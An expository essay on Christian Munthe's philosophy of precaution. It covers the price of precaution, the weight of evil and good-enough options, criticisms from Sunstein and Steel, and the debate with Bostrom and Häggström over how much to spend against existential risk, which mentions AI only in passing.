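# Christian Munthe's The Price of Precaution and Responsible Decisions about AI Risk

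## The precautionary principle and what precaution costs

Christian Munthe is professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. He has spent much of his career advising public bodies, including the Swedish government's National Council of Medical Ethics from 2000 to 2006. His book *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk* (2011) defends precaution as an ideal for environmental and technology policy against critics who thought it confused or unworkable. He argues that precaution requires sacrifices, which must not be too great but which people who want to act ethically have to be ready to make. His cases come mostly from climate policy, nuclear power and biotechnology. He has written little about artificial intelligence (AI), but his lecture slides from about 2015, *The Price of Precaution*, list it with the Large Hadron Collider and space technology as a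 paradigm case of extreme and very unclear risk.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which possible serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. The United Nations included a version in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, and the European Union wrote the principle into its treaty. When Sunstein wrote, at least fourteen international documents contained a version of it.

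Two of these texts come up often. The Rio Declaration of 1992 bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the stronger Wingspread Statement at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures outright and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* considers Rio weaker because it only removes an excuse for doing nothing.

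### The case for precaution and the charges against it

Much of the case for precaution is historical. Regulators disregarded the dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time it was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Even Sunstein, who rejects the strong form of the principle, cites a volume of case studies in which governments acted too slowly on asbestos, sulfur dioxide, a petrol additive and other hazards. He also grants that regulators don't need to be certain of harm before they act. People buy smoke alarms and insurance, and states spend heavily to reduce a small chance of a terrorist attack.

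The idea behind precaution, as the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts it, is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to commentators on AI who, he thought, had overlooked this. Munthe adds a moral argument in *Regulating New Biotechnologies for the Non-human Domain* (2017), a report for the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology. He argues that exposing other people to risk without a sufficiently important benefit resembles legal recklessness, and that doing so on poor information when better information was available resembles negligence. On this view, a risky decision can be irresponsible even if no harm results.

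Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives no direction at all, rather than a bad one. Every available step, including inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, building a nuclear plant risks an accident, but refusing to build it may mean more climate change, so a rule against any step with a possible grave outcome forbids both. Munthe calls this result decisional paralysis. According to Sunstein, people still find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whichever hazard comes most easily to mind.

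The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm raise the related objection that the principle contradicts itself. In *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (2002), they criticize the proposal that work on life-extending treatments should pause because genes that do harm in one way may protect in another. The standard example is the sickle cell gene variant. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle cell disease. Precaution seems to recommend leaving the variant alone because it protects against malaria, but also removing it because thousands of people would go on dying of sickle cell disease during a pause.

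Harris and Holm also argue that the principle's wording is incoherent if it demands proof that an activity is harmless, because such proof would have to cover every future instance of the activity, which nobody can examine. They argue that a weaker demand leads to a regress. It seems sensible to run large field trials before growing a genetically modified plant commercially, but those trials also carry a threat that hasn't been ruled out, as do the smaller trials before them and growing the plant in a laboratory. The principle would therefore block every step that could produce the information that might settle the matter.

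It is also unclear which harms are "serious" enough to count. If serious harm to one person suffices, the principle would have ruled out inventing apple pie, since people have choked on it. If harms add up across a population, the principle rules out pregnancy. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, concludes more generally that the principle cannot guide hard choices in a non-arbitrary way, and proposes weighing costs against benefits instead.

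The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Sunstein's version a straw man, because most formulations concern only severe dangers and because the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This answers the apple pie objection but is a weaker answer to the sickle cell case, where either choice risks grave harm and somebody has to compare the harms. In his encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle* (2020), Munthe accepts the objections as a list of faults that a sound version must avoid. He holds that they refute only some readings of the principle, citing *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Per Sandin's reply to Harris and Holm. The objections do refute naive precaution, the view that the mere possibility of grave harm means an activity must stop, regardless of what is lost by stopping it.

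### The requirement of precaution

Munthe's own version is the requirement of precaution. Munthe holds that when an activity "may produce great harm", "we (or society) have reason to ensure" that it does not go ahead "unless it has been shown not to impose too serious risks". This is stronger than the Rio Declaration because it gives a reason to stop an activity. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and the requirement leaves three things to be specified before it can work as a rule.

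One phrase that needs defining is "may produce great harm". Someone has to decide what counts as great harm and how likely or well supported the danger must be before the requirement applies. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any activity, and they can also miss a credible one that nobody has studied.

Another is "shown", because certainty about an empirical matter is impossible and we have to decide how much evidence is enough. Medicine licensing provides a familiar working answer. Anyone who wants to sell a drug must support the claims about its benefits and risks with research, but the standard is well below proof that no patient will ever be harmed.

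No amount of evidence can settle what counts as "too serious". That requires a moral view about which risks are worth running for which benefits. Munthe gives possible harms more weight than benefits of the same size, which he calls the weight of evil. In his view, much also depends on whether a good-enough option is available.

The paralysing principle that critics describe is one version of the general precautionary principle. It counts any conceivable disaster, demands certainty, and treats every remaining risk as too serious, so it permits nothing, including carrying on as before. Other versions do not have this result. It is hard to say which of them is right, and Munthe uses a farming example to address that question.

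### The crop and the price

In his 2011 book, and again in his report for the Swiss committee, Munthe uses the example of a new genetically modified crop. The toxins and artificial fertilizers used in modern farming seriously damage the environment, and the crop would give a sufficient harvest without them. But scientists can also describe scenarios, probable enough to take seriously, in which the crop changes the ecosystem so much that people and many sentient animals suffer very serious harm.

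The requirement of precaution seems to favor waiting until research has shown the crop to be safe enough. But present farming continues to do damage during the research, which has no natural end because the evidence can always be refined further. Read strictly, the requirement would let this known destruction continue forever to protect against a possible one, which Munthe thinks most people would regard as "moral lunacy". He finds it just as preposterous to plant the crop everywhere tomorrow with no safeguards against the disaster. A responsible decision lies somewhere between these extremes, and depends on how much certain, present harm people may or must accept to be safer against a possible later harm.

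They accept the price of precaution, and the crop example shows its three parts. The first is direct expense, since the research takes money, skilled people and time that could have gone to more certain benefits. The second is the new risks that the precaution itself creates, since field trials put a little of the uncertain crop into the open, and tests may harm the animals or plants used in them. The third is the benefits lost or delayed, here every season of lower pesticide and fertilizer use that farmers would have had. The harm to Harris and Holm's dying patients belongs to this third part. Munthe counts that harm as part of the price and asks whether the pause is worth it, whereas a defender of naive precaution would need to deny that the pause harms them.

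The price of precaution rises with the length of the delay and with how much harm current practices do in the meantime. Precautions much milder than a ban also have a price. For instance, developers can make a genetically modified crop sterile so that it won't spread into the wild. But then farmers can't save seed from their own harvest and must buy it again each year, and the crop's environmental benefits reach only those who can afford it.

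This makes precaution more demanding than "better safe than sorry", because we can regret safety measures too. Munthe is also closer to Sunstein than their opposed titles suggest. Both want to consider every risk, including those of regulation. They disagree about whether ordinary cost-benefit balancing is enough. Munthe thinks it leaves out at least one thing, the moral reason to improve one's information before imposing a risk on others.

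### Two shortcuts: an absolute ban and a threshold

Munthe thinks even the risk of human extinction must be weighed. He therefore rejects a rule the German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed in 1979, that nobody may risk the extermination of humanity, however unlikely it is. Munthe takes extinction very seriously, but every option carries some slight chance of ending in it, so an absolute ban on risking it forbids every option and leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described. The ban also makes scientific information useless, because it forbids large and minute risks equally.

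A person can obey an absolute rule against killing by not killing, but no choice guarantees the absence of risk. Munthe therefore argues that a principle about risk has to direct people, as a matter of degree, toward less serious risks and away from more serious ones. Extinction is a clear example, because the technologies that might cause it overlap with those that might prevent it. Munthe's slides mention geoengineering, AI and space technology as possible protections against extreme risks, so halting their development could itself be an extreme risk.

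A defender of Jonas might fall back on banning only those extinction risks that exceed some minimum probability. This is the other shortcut, a de minimis threshold below which a risk may be ignored. Many writers have proposed it to avoid paralysis, and it does reduce the number of risks to consider, but it is difficult to decide where to set the threshold.

If a regulator ignores every risk with a probability below one in a million, it will ignore a one-in-two-million chance of killing a billion people, where the expected toll is 500 deaths, but still consider a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of killing one person. Any fixed threshold has this defect, and it violates the rule in *The Price of Precaution* that worse failures must be less likely before anyone ignores them. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, a paper on existential risk (the possible destruction of humanity or of nearly everything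 of value), Munthe (2019) objects that the choice of threshold is arbitrary. He adds that the reason for caring about formidable dangers is their size, and that dismissing them because they are uncertain goes against that reason.

Munthe argues that it is circular to defend a threshold for ignoring remote possibilities by saying that nobody has time to investigate them all. He accepts that investigation takes time and effort, but to say that it takes too much, one must already know how high the price of precaution may be, which is the question the threshold was meant to avoid. He finds the same circularity in proposals to ignore dangers for which the evidence is poor, since deciding how good the evidence must be requires deciding how much effort people should spend on getting it.

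This is a convincing argument against starting from a threshold, but not against having one, and Munthe does not claim otherwise. In the Swiss report he says that regulation needs a cut-off somewhere. He even accepts a rigid one, provided that crossing it triggers closer scrutiny and not an automatic ban. His example is a rule that sends every biotechnology that interacts with complex natural systems to further assessment. Where to set the cut-off still depends on the price it would impose.

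### Four conditions on an acceptable principle

Munthe thinks that writers on the ethics of precaution, despite their disagreements, have come close to agreeing that a position on precaution must not be arbitrary. An argument against one technology has to count equally against every other technology with the same features. Some opponents of genetically modified crops object that farmers come to depend on a single commercial supplier, but patients depend on drug companies in the same way, so the objection must apply to medicines as well or be dropped. The same requirement applies to arguments in favor of a technology. If large benefits were enough to exempt a technology from precautionary rules, most safety regulation of new drugs and workplace chemicals would have to go.

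The principle must also be free of paradox, which means at least one option is permissible and no option is both required and forbidden. It must be proportionate too, so no single consideration settles the matter, whether it is a possible catastrophe, a missing piece of evidence or a promised benefit. Once a level of safety is justified, regulators should reach it in the least burdensome way available. What is proportionate can change over time. A knowledge gap (a lack of facts needed to judge which decision is right) may justify strict rules for a new technology but no longer justify them twenty years later, when researchers have closed most of it.

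Finally, applying the principle requires comparing all the options, including the status quo. Munthe thinks much existing regulation fails to do this. Authorities typically test a new product against a preset level of safety and ignore how safe current practice is. The European Union assesses modified crops one product at a time, so it doesn't examine the combined effect of a whole family of them. Familiar practices need assessment too, because people have moved species, redirected rivers and reshaped landscapes for millennia with very little understanding of the consequences, and much of what they did is irreversible. In the crop case, the options to compare are planting now, waiting for more research, growing the crop only behind barriers, and continuing present farming, including the risks from its pesticides and fertilizers.

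## Munthe's theory of when a risk may responsibly be imposed

A decision-maker needs some way to rank the options. Decision theory offers one, but it evaluates a choice only by whether it serves the chooser's own aims. A factory owner who stores explosives carelessly to save money can be rational by this standard if the neighbors bear most of the danger. The fault in this choice is moral, so Munthe treats precaution as a question of responsibility.

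Some writers have tried to base precaution on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion disaster counts as much as a likely one. It also can't rank options that share the same worst outcome, as they usually do when that outcome is human extinction. In the 2011 book, Munthe groups maximin's limits under plausibility, applicability and status. Even where maximin is a reasonable rule for a cautious person, it doesn't determine what risks that person may impose on others.

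Most moral theories have a different gap because they judge an act by what it actually does, for example whether it kills somebody or violates a right. Munthe calls this factualism and argues that it leaves them without an account of risk. If someone drives home drunk and hurts nobody, a theory of this kind gives little reason to object, and it provides no guidance beforehand, when nobody knows how the trip will end. In his encyclopedia entry, Munthe finds the same problem in several traditions. Rights theorists have to assume that exposure to a risk is itself a kind of harm or loss. Virtue ethicists assess the character of decision-makers, but policy requires assessing the options.

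Many consequentialists would reply that they already judge acts by expected value, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Munthe's disagreement with them is about whether expected harms and benefits of equal size cancel out.

### The scale of precaution

Munthe pictures degrees of precaution as a line that runs from extreme precaution, which leads to decisional paralysis, to extreme lack of precaution, where people disregard possible great harm. The midpoint is risk neutrality, the view that a risk of harm and a chance of benefit cancel out when their expected sizes are equal. For a risk-neutral person, a 10% risk of losing 100 lives cancels a 50% chance of saving 20.

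According to Munthe, responsible decisions lie between risk neutrality and extreme precaution. He considers anything less cautious than risk neutrality irresponsible because he thinks a harm is always at least as important as a benefit of the same size. Imposing a risk is therefore at least as irresponsible as preventing an equally large chance of benefit. He leaves aside whether the harm is especially serious in kind and whether it falls on people unfairly.

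The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that people who call for more precaution may only be saying that optimism about technology makes actual decisions irresponsible, and that these decisions should be brought up to risk neutrality. Munthe agrees that this change alone may require much higher prices of precaution in many areas. One can therefore think that present policy is reckless without accepting the rest of Munthe's theory.

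Munthe goes beyond risk neutrality by adding the weight of evil, which he bases on the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them by the same amount.

This view needs a way to tell harms from missing benefits, and Munthe notes that withholding a benefit can count as harming. In his crop example, we can describe lower pesticide damage as a benefit of planting the crop, or continued pesticide damage as a harm of waiting. The extra weight given to harms counts only against the crop under the first description, but it counts on both sides under the second and may change nothing. Munthe insists on assessing the status quo like any other option, which points to the second description. If so, the weight of evil favors inaction much less than it first appears.

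### The lottery argument

Munthe's main argument against stopping at risk neutrality compares a bet with even odds of winning or losing €1 to a bet with even odds of winning or losing €10,000. Both have an expected gain of zero, so a risk-neutral person should be indifferent between them. Most people think the bets differ significantly, and Munthe concludes that outcomes have moral significance beyond their contribution to expected value. In the encyclopedia entry, Munthe raises the stakes to losing all one's possessions or doubling them.

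But people have ordinary reasons to avoid the large bet. The €10,000 that someone relies on for rent and food is worth more to them than an extra €10,000 would be. Losing would reduce their well-being more than winning would increase it, so even someone who is risk-neutral about well-being will decline. The difference is even larger if the bet is to double everything they own, because losing would ruin them.

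Munthe could stipulate that the loss and the gain are equal in well-being. Some people would still prefer the small bet, but this could be risk aversion, a general dislike of uncertain prospects. We can separate risk aversion from the weight of evil by looking at a choice without losses. Many people would take €10,000 for certain over even odds of €20,000 or nothing. Neither option harms anyone, so the weight of evil can't explain the preference. Risk aversion and the falling value of extra money can explain both this choice and the one in Munthe's example. Sunstein, who regards the tendency to feel losses more keenly than forgone gains as a bias, could say that Munthe has turned it into a moral principle.

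Munthe also replaces the money with moral stakes. In one gamble a person keeps or breaks a minor promise to a friend, and in the other the person murders or doesn't murder the friend. Clearly it's worth risking the broken promise to avoid risking the murder. But a risk-neutral person would make the same choice, because murder is so much worse than breaking a minor promise. The gambles have equal expected value only if not murdering a friend is as good as murdering one is bad, which nobody thinks.

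The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who draws on Munthe's theory, gives a better case in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025). He imagines people driving an injured stranger to hospital a little less carefully than usual, to spare the stranger chronic pain. The slightly higher risk to pedestrians seems justified, but it would not be if the drive merely made somebody's pleasure more intense. This is partly because sparing someone chronic pain is a larger gain than most pleasures. Many people would probably still object if the pleasure were an equally large gain, though, and this is some evidence for giving harms extra weight, to which the bets add little.

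### Knowledge gaps and the price of delay

The bets come with known odds, but every real decision involves gaps in knowledge. What counts as a gap depends on the standard people use. A reliable estimate of the range of deaths a technology may cause is enough if they judge it by that rough range, but leaves a gap if they want an exact number. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to tolerate the gaps or to delay, and how much to spend on narrowing them.

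Standard risk analysis gives no obvious answer to how much research to do before deciding, because it starts from an estimate of the risks and benefits that more research could always revise. We could skip the research if we knew it wouldn't change the decision, but often the only way to find out is to do it. Munthe instead proposes a moral principle that there is always some reason, though never a conclusive one, to improve the evidence before deciding. People must therefore compare "delay and investigate", which has its own price of precaution, with the other options.

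Munthe also suggests when a delay has to end. At some point, knowledge of a new technology will be about as good as it was for technologies that regulators have already accepted for full assessment, and they should then assess the new one too. This rule is less reassuring if the new technology could do far more damage than any of the earlier ones.

Economists use value-of-information analysis to decide how much to investigate. They estimate how likely a study is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be, then compare the expected improvement with the study's cost. Munthe calls this approach "mostly normatively inert or arbitrary". He accepts that it can show that some gaps in knowledge are harmless because closing them would make no difference, but he thinks it leaves most cases unresolved.

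This seems too dismissive, because the method does yield a definite answer once someone supplies probabilities and values. But Munthe is right that the answer depends on a prior moral view. An example with numbers invented for this report shows how. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a harm of 500, while not using it is worth 0. Its expected value is 90 − 50 = +40. With a perfect test, people would use the technology only if it were safe, which would raise the expected value to +90, so the test is worth up to 50.

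If harms are instead given a weight of 2, the technology's value becomes 90 − 100 = −10, so without a test people should not use it, which gives them 0. With the test they still get +90, so the test is now worth up to 90. Giving harms more moral weight has nearly doubled the most the test could be worth, even though the facts are the same.

### What Steel's theory leaves open

The main rival theory comes from a book by the philosopher of science Daniel Steel. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, Munthe (2015) calls the book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution to date. Steel builds each version of the precautionary principle from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. For example, a version might recommend postponing a technology if the damage could be catastrophic and precedents indicate that the technology would cause it.

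Steel adds two constraints. Consistency requires that a version of the precautionary principle not rule out the precaution it recommends. Efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. He also defends epistemic precaution, which lets scientists consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much evidence to require. For example, it's reasonable to demand more evidence for a claim about a drug's safety than for one about quasars.

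Munthe accepts efficiency but points out that it doesn't determine how much safety to aim for. A short field trial may achieve a modest level of safety with the least sacrifice, and a ban may do the same for a very high level. Both are efficient, but the sacrifices they require differ enormously. Steel's consistency condition has a similar limit. It shows that a principle that forbids everything can't justify any particular precaution. Munthe says this makes the principle useless in practice, like a rule against torturing unicorns, but doesn't show that it is wrong. He therefore keeps his own condition against decisional paralysis. Steel regards that condition as a misunderstanding of consistency, but Munthe thinks the two conditions are compatible.

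Steel and Munthe also disagree about why precaution matters at all. Steel argues that it matters because, historically, many governments acted too late and relatively few acted too early. Munthe objects that calling those delays errors already assumes a view about how high a price of precaution governments should have accepted. Munthe has a point about contested cases, but hardly any ethical view would approve of the delay over asbestos.

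Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, worries that Steel would count the same harm two or three times. For example, scientists would apply cautious standards of evidence to a modified crop, and the government would tell regulators to use precautionary rules. The regulators would then judge the scientists' already cautious report by a precautionary rule made for such crops.

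Munthe's theory may have the same problem. In the numerical example, the weight of evil alone raised the value of testing from 50 to 90. If people then add a separate moral reason to improve the evidence, they may be counting their concern about the harm twice. Munthe can answer that the separate reason is about negligence, which is wrong even when nobody expects great harm, but he would still have to explain how much that reason adds to the value of testing.

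### Simple and relative progressiveness

Munthe considers two accounts of how heavy the weight of evil should be. On simple progressiveness, the weight grows with the size of the harm, so a harm five times as large counts for more than five times as much. This fits people's special concern about catastrophes, but it leaves out the available alternatives. Suppose a new treatment for a serious disease may have severe side effects. Trying it is easier to justify if there is no other therapy than if a decent one exists, even though the possible side effects are the same.

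Munthe uses relative progressiveness to account for the alternatives. If an available option is good enough, meaning it has an acceptable mix of risks, chances of benefit and evidence, the risks of more dangerous options become harder to justify. This option may be current practice or something nobody has adopted yet, such as a more cautious version of the new technology with better safety barriers.

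If no good-enough option exists and harms have a weight of 1, the invented technology from the earlier example has a value of +40, and using it is better than doing nothing. If an existing method that is certain to yield +20 is good enough, and its presence raises the weight to 2, the technology's value falls to −10. The existing method is then the better choice, although nothing about the technology has changed. A risk-neutral person would still value the technology at +40 and choose it.

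People can sometimes responsibly choose a riskier option even when a good-enough one is available. If the technology's possible benefit were 200 instead of 100, it would be worth 180 − 100 = +80 even at the higher weight, and people could responsibly choose it. If the benefit stayed at 100 but the existing method were worth +50, the existing method would be better even under risk neutrality. Relative progressiveness makes a difference only when the riskier option has the higher ordinary expected value.

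A decision theorist might object that the ranking is unstable, because the technology is better than doing nothing until the existing method becomes available, and worse afterwards. Munthe can reply that alternatives often affect how we judge a risk. A surgeon who uses a dangerous technique is more blameworthy if a safe one was available. This explains why the surgeon should prefer the safe technique, but it's less clear why having a safe technique available should make the dangerous one worse than not operating at all.

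Another objection is that Munthe doesn't say how large the weight should be. He says only that it can vary, and his 2011 book lists the lack of numerical exactness among the theory's problems. In the example, the technology is better than the existing method if the weight is below 1.4 and worse if it is above. Two regulators who both accept the theory could therefore reach opposite decisions if one used a weight of 1.3 and the other used 1.5.

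The theory is more useful in lopsided cases. Munthe gives the example of a product whose only benefit is helping a company keep its market share. When the benefit is that small and decent alternatives exist, almost any weight gives the same answer. At the other extreme, people in dire circumstances may take larger risks because they have no good enough alternative. But if richer countries could provide a safer solution, the price of precaution goes up again, and Munthe thinks the richer countries have to bear it.

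### What counts as good enough

Relative progressiveness also applies to how long to investigate. Munthe imagines ten options for a new agricultural biotechnology, O0 to O9. O0 is to use it immediately and O9 is never to use it. From O1 to O8, society spends more and more time and money studying the ecological threat and ways to manage it. Suppose O5 is good enough, taking into account the value of a well-founded decision. O0 to O4 are then irresponsible to different degrees, and the price of the options beyond O5 is increasingly hard to justify. Society should carry out O5 and then decide whether to use the technology, even though more research would have produced better evidence.

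The theory explains why O1 to O4 are worse than O5. They leave more of the ecological risk unexamined, and that risk is harder to justify when O5 is available. O6 to O9 are more cautious than O5 about the new technology, so they are harder to justify than O5 only if the damage from delaying, which means another few years of present farming, counts as a serious harm.

All of this depends on what makes O5 good enough, a problem Munthe says he hasn't solved. One approach he considers defines "good enough" relative to each situation, so that some compromise option always qualifies. The other uses an absolute standard, which all of the available options might meet, or none of them.

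His life-expectancy cases count against the relative approach. Suppose people live to 300, and a new technology with unclear risks might extend this to 400 or 500. Every option is more than good enough, so hardly any additional risk seems worth taking. Now suppose the options are life expectancies of 30, 40 and 50. None of them is good enough, and it would be a mistake to call 40 acceptable because it's in the middle. The two sets of options have the same structure, so they are hard to distinguish using a purely relative definition.

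In 2017 Munthe still wrote that whether an option is satisfactory can depend on what else is available. By 2019 he found an absolute standard more attractive, partly because of the problem of how much to spend on reducing existential risk, but he hasn't said what the standard should be. A 2014 review in *Ethics, Policy and Environment* describes his book as an attempt to find the moral basis of the requirement of precaution. Springer, the book's publisher, quotes a reviewer who finds the argument for the requirement convincing and the defense of its practical usability plausible. Although the argument doesn't need a definition of "good enough", much of the requirement's practical usability depends on one.

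The missing standard affects how much risk researchers may take to extend life. If the present life expectancy of about 80 is good enough, the risks of life-extending treatments weigh more heavily, and the patients in Harris and Holm's example may have to wait. If it isn't, these patients are in a situation closer to that of people who can expect to live to 30, and researchers may take greater risks to help them.

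## The dispute over how much to spend against existential risk

The lack of a standard for "good enough" matters most when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because almost any sacrifice seems small next to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for putting such risks first. He argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that many theories of value imply that even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

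The reason is the number of people who could still live. Bostrom estimates that there will be at least 10¹⁶ future people if humanity lasts another billion years on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then saves 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people today. Bostrom therefore proposes maximizing the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this maxipok and offers it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

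Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, made a similar point without the figures. If a disaster kills 99% of humanity, the survivors can still have a vast number of descendants, but if it kills everyone, there will be none. Parfit concluded that losing the last 1% would be much worse than losing the first 99%.

*Harbingers of Doom*, a series on the skeptical blog Debunking Denialism, objects that this reasoning would make contraception worse than genocide, since contraception also prevents future people from existing. The objection is weak as it stands, because a couple who use contraception don't end the succession of generations. But the reasoning does assume that failing to bring happy people into existence is a loss comparable to a death, and many people reject that assumption.

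### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Munthe attacked this way of thinking in a blog post in February 2015. He took plans to move people to other planets as his example, and set out the argument for them in five steps:

1. A technology might prevent some existential catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be extremely bad.
3. So if it was going to happen, preventing it would be extremely good.
4. So if it was going to happen, having a technology that works would be extremely good.
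5. So there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on investigating the technology and perhaps building it.

These steps leave out how likely the catastrophe is and how likely the technology is to work, so Munthe thinks the argument has the same form as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God, or at least try to, whatever the evidence, because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* notes that this was among the first uses of decision theory and that it relies on the concept of infinity. Munthe concludes that anyone who finds the existential risk argument convincing should also be attending mass, and he doubts that its advocates do.

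He adds that both arguments leave out what people would give up. There are countless possible catastrophes and countless technologies that might help, and nobody can afford to invest seriously in all of them. Most of the money would probably be wasted, when it could have gone to problems such as global poverty, where people know more about what works.

Munthe's five-step version of Bostrom's argument leaves out the probability by which Bostrom multiplies the stakes. This omission matters less than it might, because when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, even an extremely small probability can justify a large sacrifice.

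Munthe also doubts that human extinction is necessarily bad. His lecture slides give four reasons it might not be. Human life may be less valuable than people think, as the philosopher David Benatar argues. Humanity might evolve into an equally valuable kind of being. Superintelligent machines with equally valuable qualities might replace people peacefully and painlessly. Or other creatures might gain enough from a non-violent human disappearance to make up for it. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) makes a similar complaint in his review of *Here Be Dragons*, a book on existential risk by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He says Häggström gives no argument that humanity's survival is desirable.

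This doubt is weaker than it seems. Bostrom worries about losing a valuable future, so he would not count it as a catastrophe if beings whose lives are as good as ours peacefully succeeded us. Munthe himself wrote in 2019 that the idea of an ultimate harm fits any theory of value, including one centered on ecosystems, as long as nearly everything valuable could be destroyed. Benatar's view is a deeper challenge, but even someone who accepts it can object to a disaster that kills eight billion people.

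### Häggström's replies

Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He commented on Munthe's paper at a seminar in Stockholm in April 2015 and responded to the blog post in *Here Be Dragons* the following year.

Munthe begins with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager: religions make incompatible demands, so attending mass may please one god and anger another, and the wager supports no particular action. He argues that the existential risk argument has the same defect. People can imagine so many catastrophes that the argument either supports no specific action or requires them to spend everything on the first catastrophe they think of. By the same logic, a person should walk into the first church they pass and stay there praying. Munthe thinks comparing the options doesn't help, because each one justifies spending everything, which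 would leave no money for the others.

Häggström's argument is stronger here. The reasons for serving rival gods cancel out because serving one offends another, but tracking asteroids doesn't make a pandemic more likely, so a government can pay for some protection against both. Munthe's answer works only where a measure against one danger increases another. AI may be such a case, since it could cause some catastrophes and help to prevent others.

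Häggström also says that the scenarios in the literature on existential risk are better supported by evidence than any doctrine of hell. Munthe sees this as an unstated de minimis threshold, and therefore arbitrary. But Häggström doesn't need a threshold. If the evidence makes one danger a thousand times as probable as another equally bad one, it gets a thousand times the weight, and no danger has to be excluded. This weighting doesn't work for Pascal, because an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Bostrom's stakes are finite, so evidence can change the result.

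According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström's last defense is that an unknown probability need not be a low one. The blog replies that Pascal never said God was improbable either. He wrote that reason could not decide whether God exists, and recommended betting on God anyway. Häggström is right that ignorance is no reason to treat a danger as remote, but it is also no reason to treat it as likely. If a catastrophe's probability is simply unknown, the comparison with Pascal holds, and only positive evidence for the danger can refute it.

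The remaining reply is that Häggström wants only a moderate amount of research into existential risks, and believes other advocates do too. Munthe doubts this is true of Bostrom, who calls for making the prevention of existential risk a global priority. Munthe also argues that the advocates need to explain why people should stop at a moderate amount if ultimate harm matters as much as they say, and why the issue is urgent if a moderate amount is right.

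Munthe has the better argument here, at least in theory. Bergström reads Häggström as drawn to the conclusion that people should spend nearly everything they can on reducing the risk of extinction, while also resisting it. In Häggström's own example, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon, and the president of the United States can remove the risk only by killing everyone in the country. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected loss from sparing Germany is 10 billion lives, over a hundred times its population. Häggström still opposes the killing, because he thinks some acts are wrong whatever their expected benefit. But that principle gives no reason to limit spending.

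In practice, moderation is easier to defend. When governments spend little on a subject, the first studies are cheap and may be very informative, and people can know that they should do more without knowing how much would be too much. Häggström's recommendations are moderate in this sense, and include more funding for research on the future and shifting AI research toward safety without a general ban.

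### The black hole challenge

In his 2019 paper, Munthe treats the dispute as a problem for everyone who takes existential risk seriously, including himself. They must explain how a theory that recognizes the urgency of existential risks can justify any limit on the time and money people spend on them, which he calls the black hole challenge.

The challenge starts from the need to decide when to stop investigating. Institutions usually settle this with a rule, such as a court's rules of procedure or a drug regulator's fixed requirements for evidence. Nobody can prove that the rule stops the inquiry at the right point, but a workable rule is enough because at some stage deciding matters more than being more certain. Munthe thinks this defense fails when the harm is ultimate, because no decision seems more important than making sure about the end of everything. Steel's rule of choosing the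 least burdensome precaution sets no limit either, and giving larger harms more than proportionate weight makes the problem worse.

For dangers that exist whatever people do, such as a meteorite impact, the challenge is deciding how much to spend on protection. For dangers that come from useful technologies, it is deciding how long to study the technology before choosing whether to use it. In the slides, Munthe calls space technology "an economic black hole" that could use up all available resources, "possibly to no good at all".

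### Two ways to set a limit

One of Munthe's solutions relies on his idea that risks become harder to justify when a good-enough option is available. If a certain amount of work on an existential risk is good enough, people have less reason to pay for more. This requires an absolute standard for "good enough". If the term meant a compromise between whatever is at stake in a given situation, an almost infinitely bad outcome would outweigh everything else, and people would have to spend everything on preventing it. With an absolute standard, people could decide they had done enough about meteorites. They wouldn't have to abandon clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for a migration to other stars, which may be impossible.

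Munthe admits that further work may show the theory can't supply such a standard. Even if it can, the standard might not help when every option leaves a high risk of extinction, because perhaps no option would be good enough and the limit would never take effect.

His other solution is to fix end- and exit-points in advance, for practical reasons. People are reluctant to commit effort to vague prospects, so they are more willing to begin an ambitious project if it has a concrete plan with a set end. Once they begin, they tend to find new reasons to continue. Munthe expects that without fixed limits, people will neglect existential risks, which seem too overwhelming to engage with, and overspend on lesser ones. For example, a government could fund a ten-year search for dangerous asteroids and stop early if it had found nine-tenths of the large ones.

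Munthe compares an unlimited duty to prevent extinction to a computer security rule that requires very complicated passwords. People write such passwords down, which leaves the system less secure than a milder rule would. Likewise, an unlimited duty may produce less protection than a limited one that people will actually carry out.

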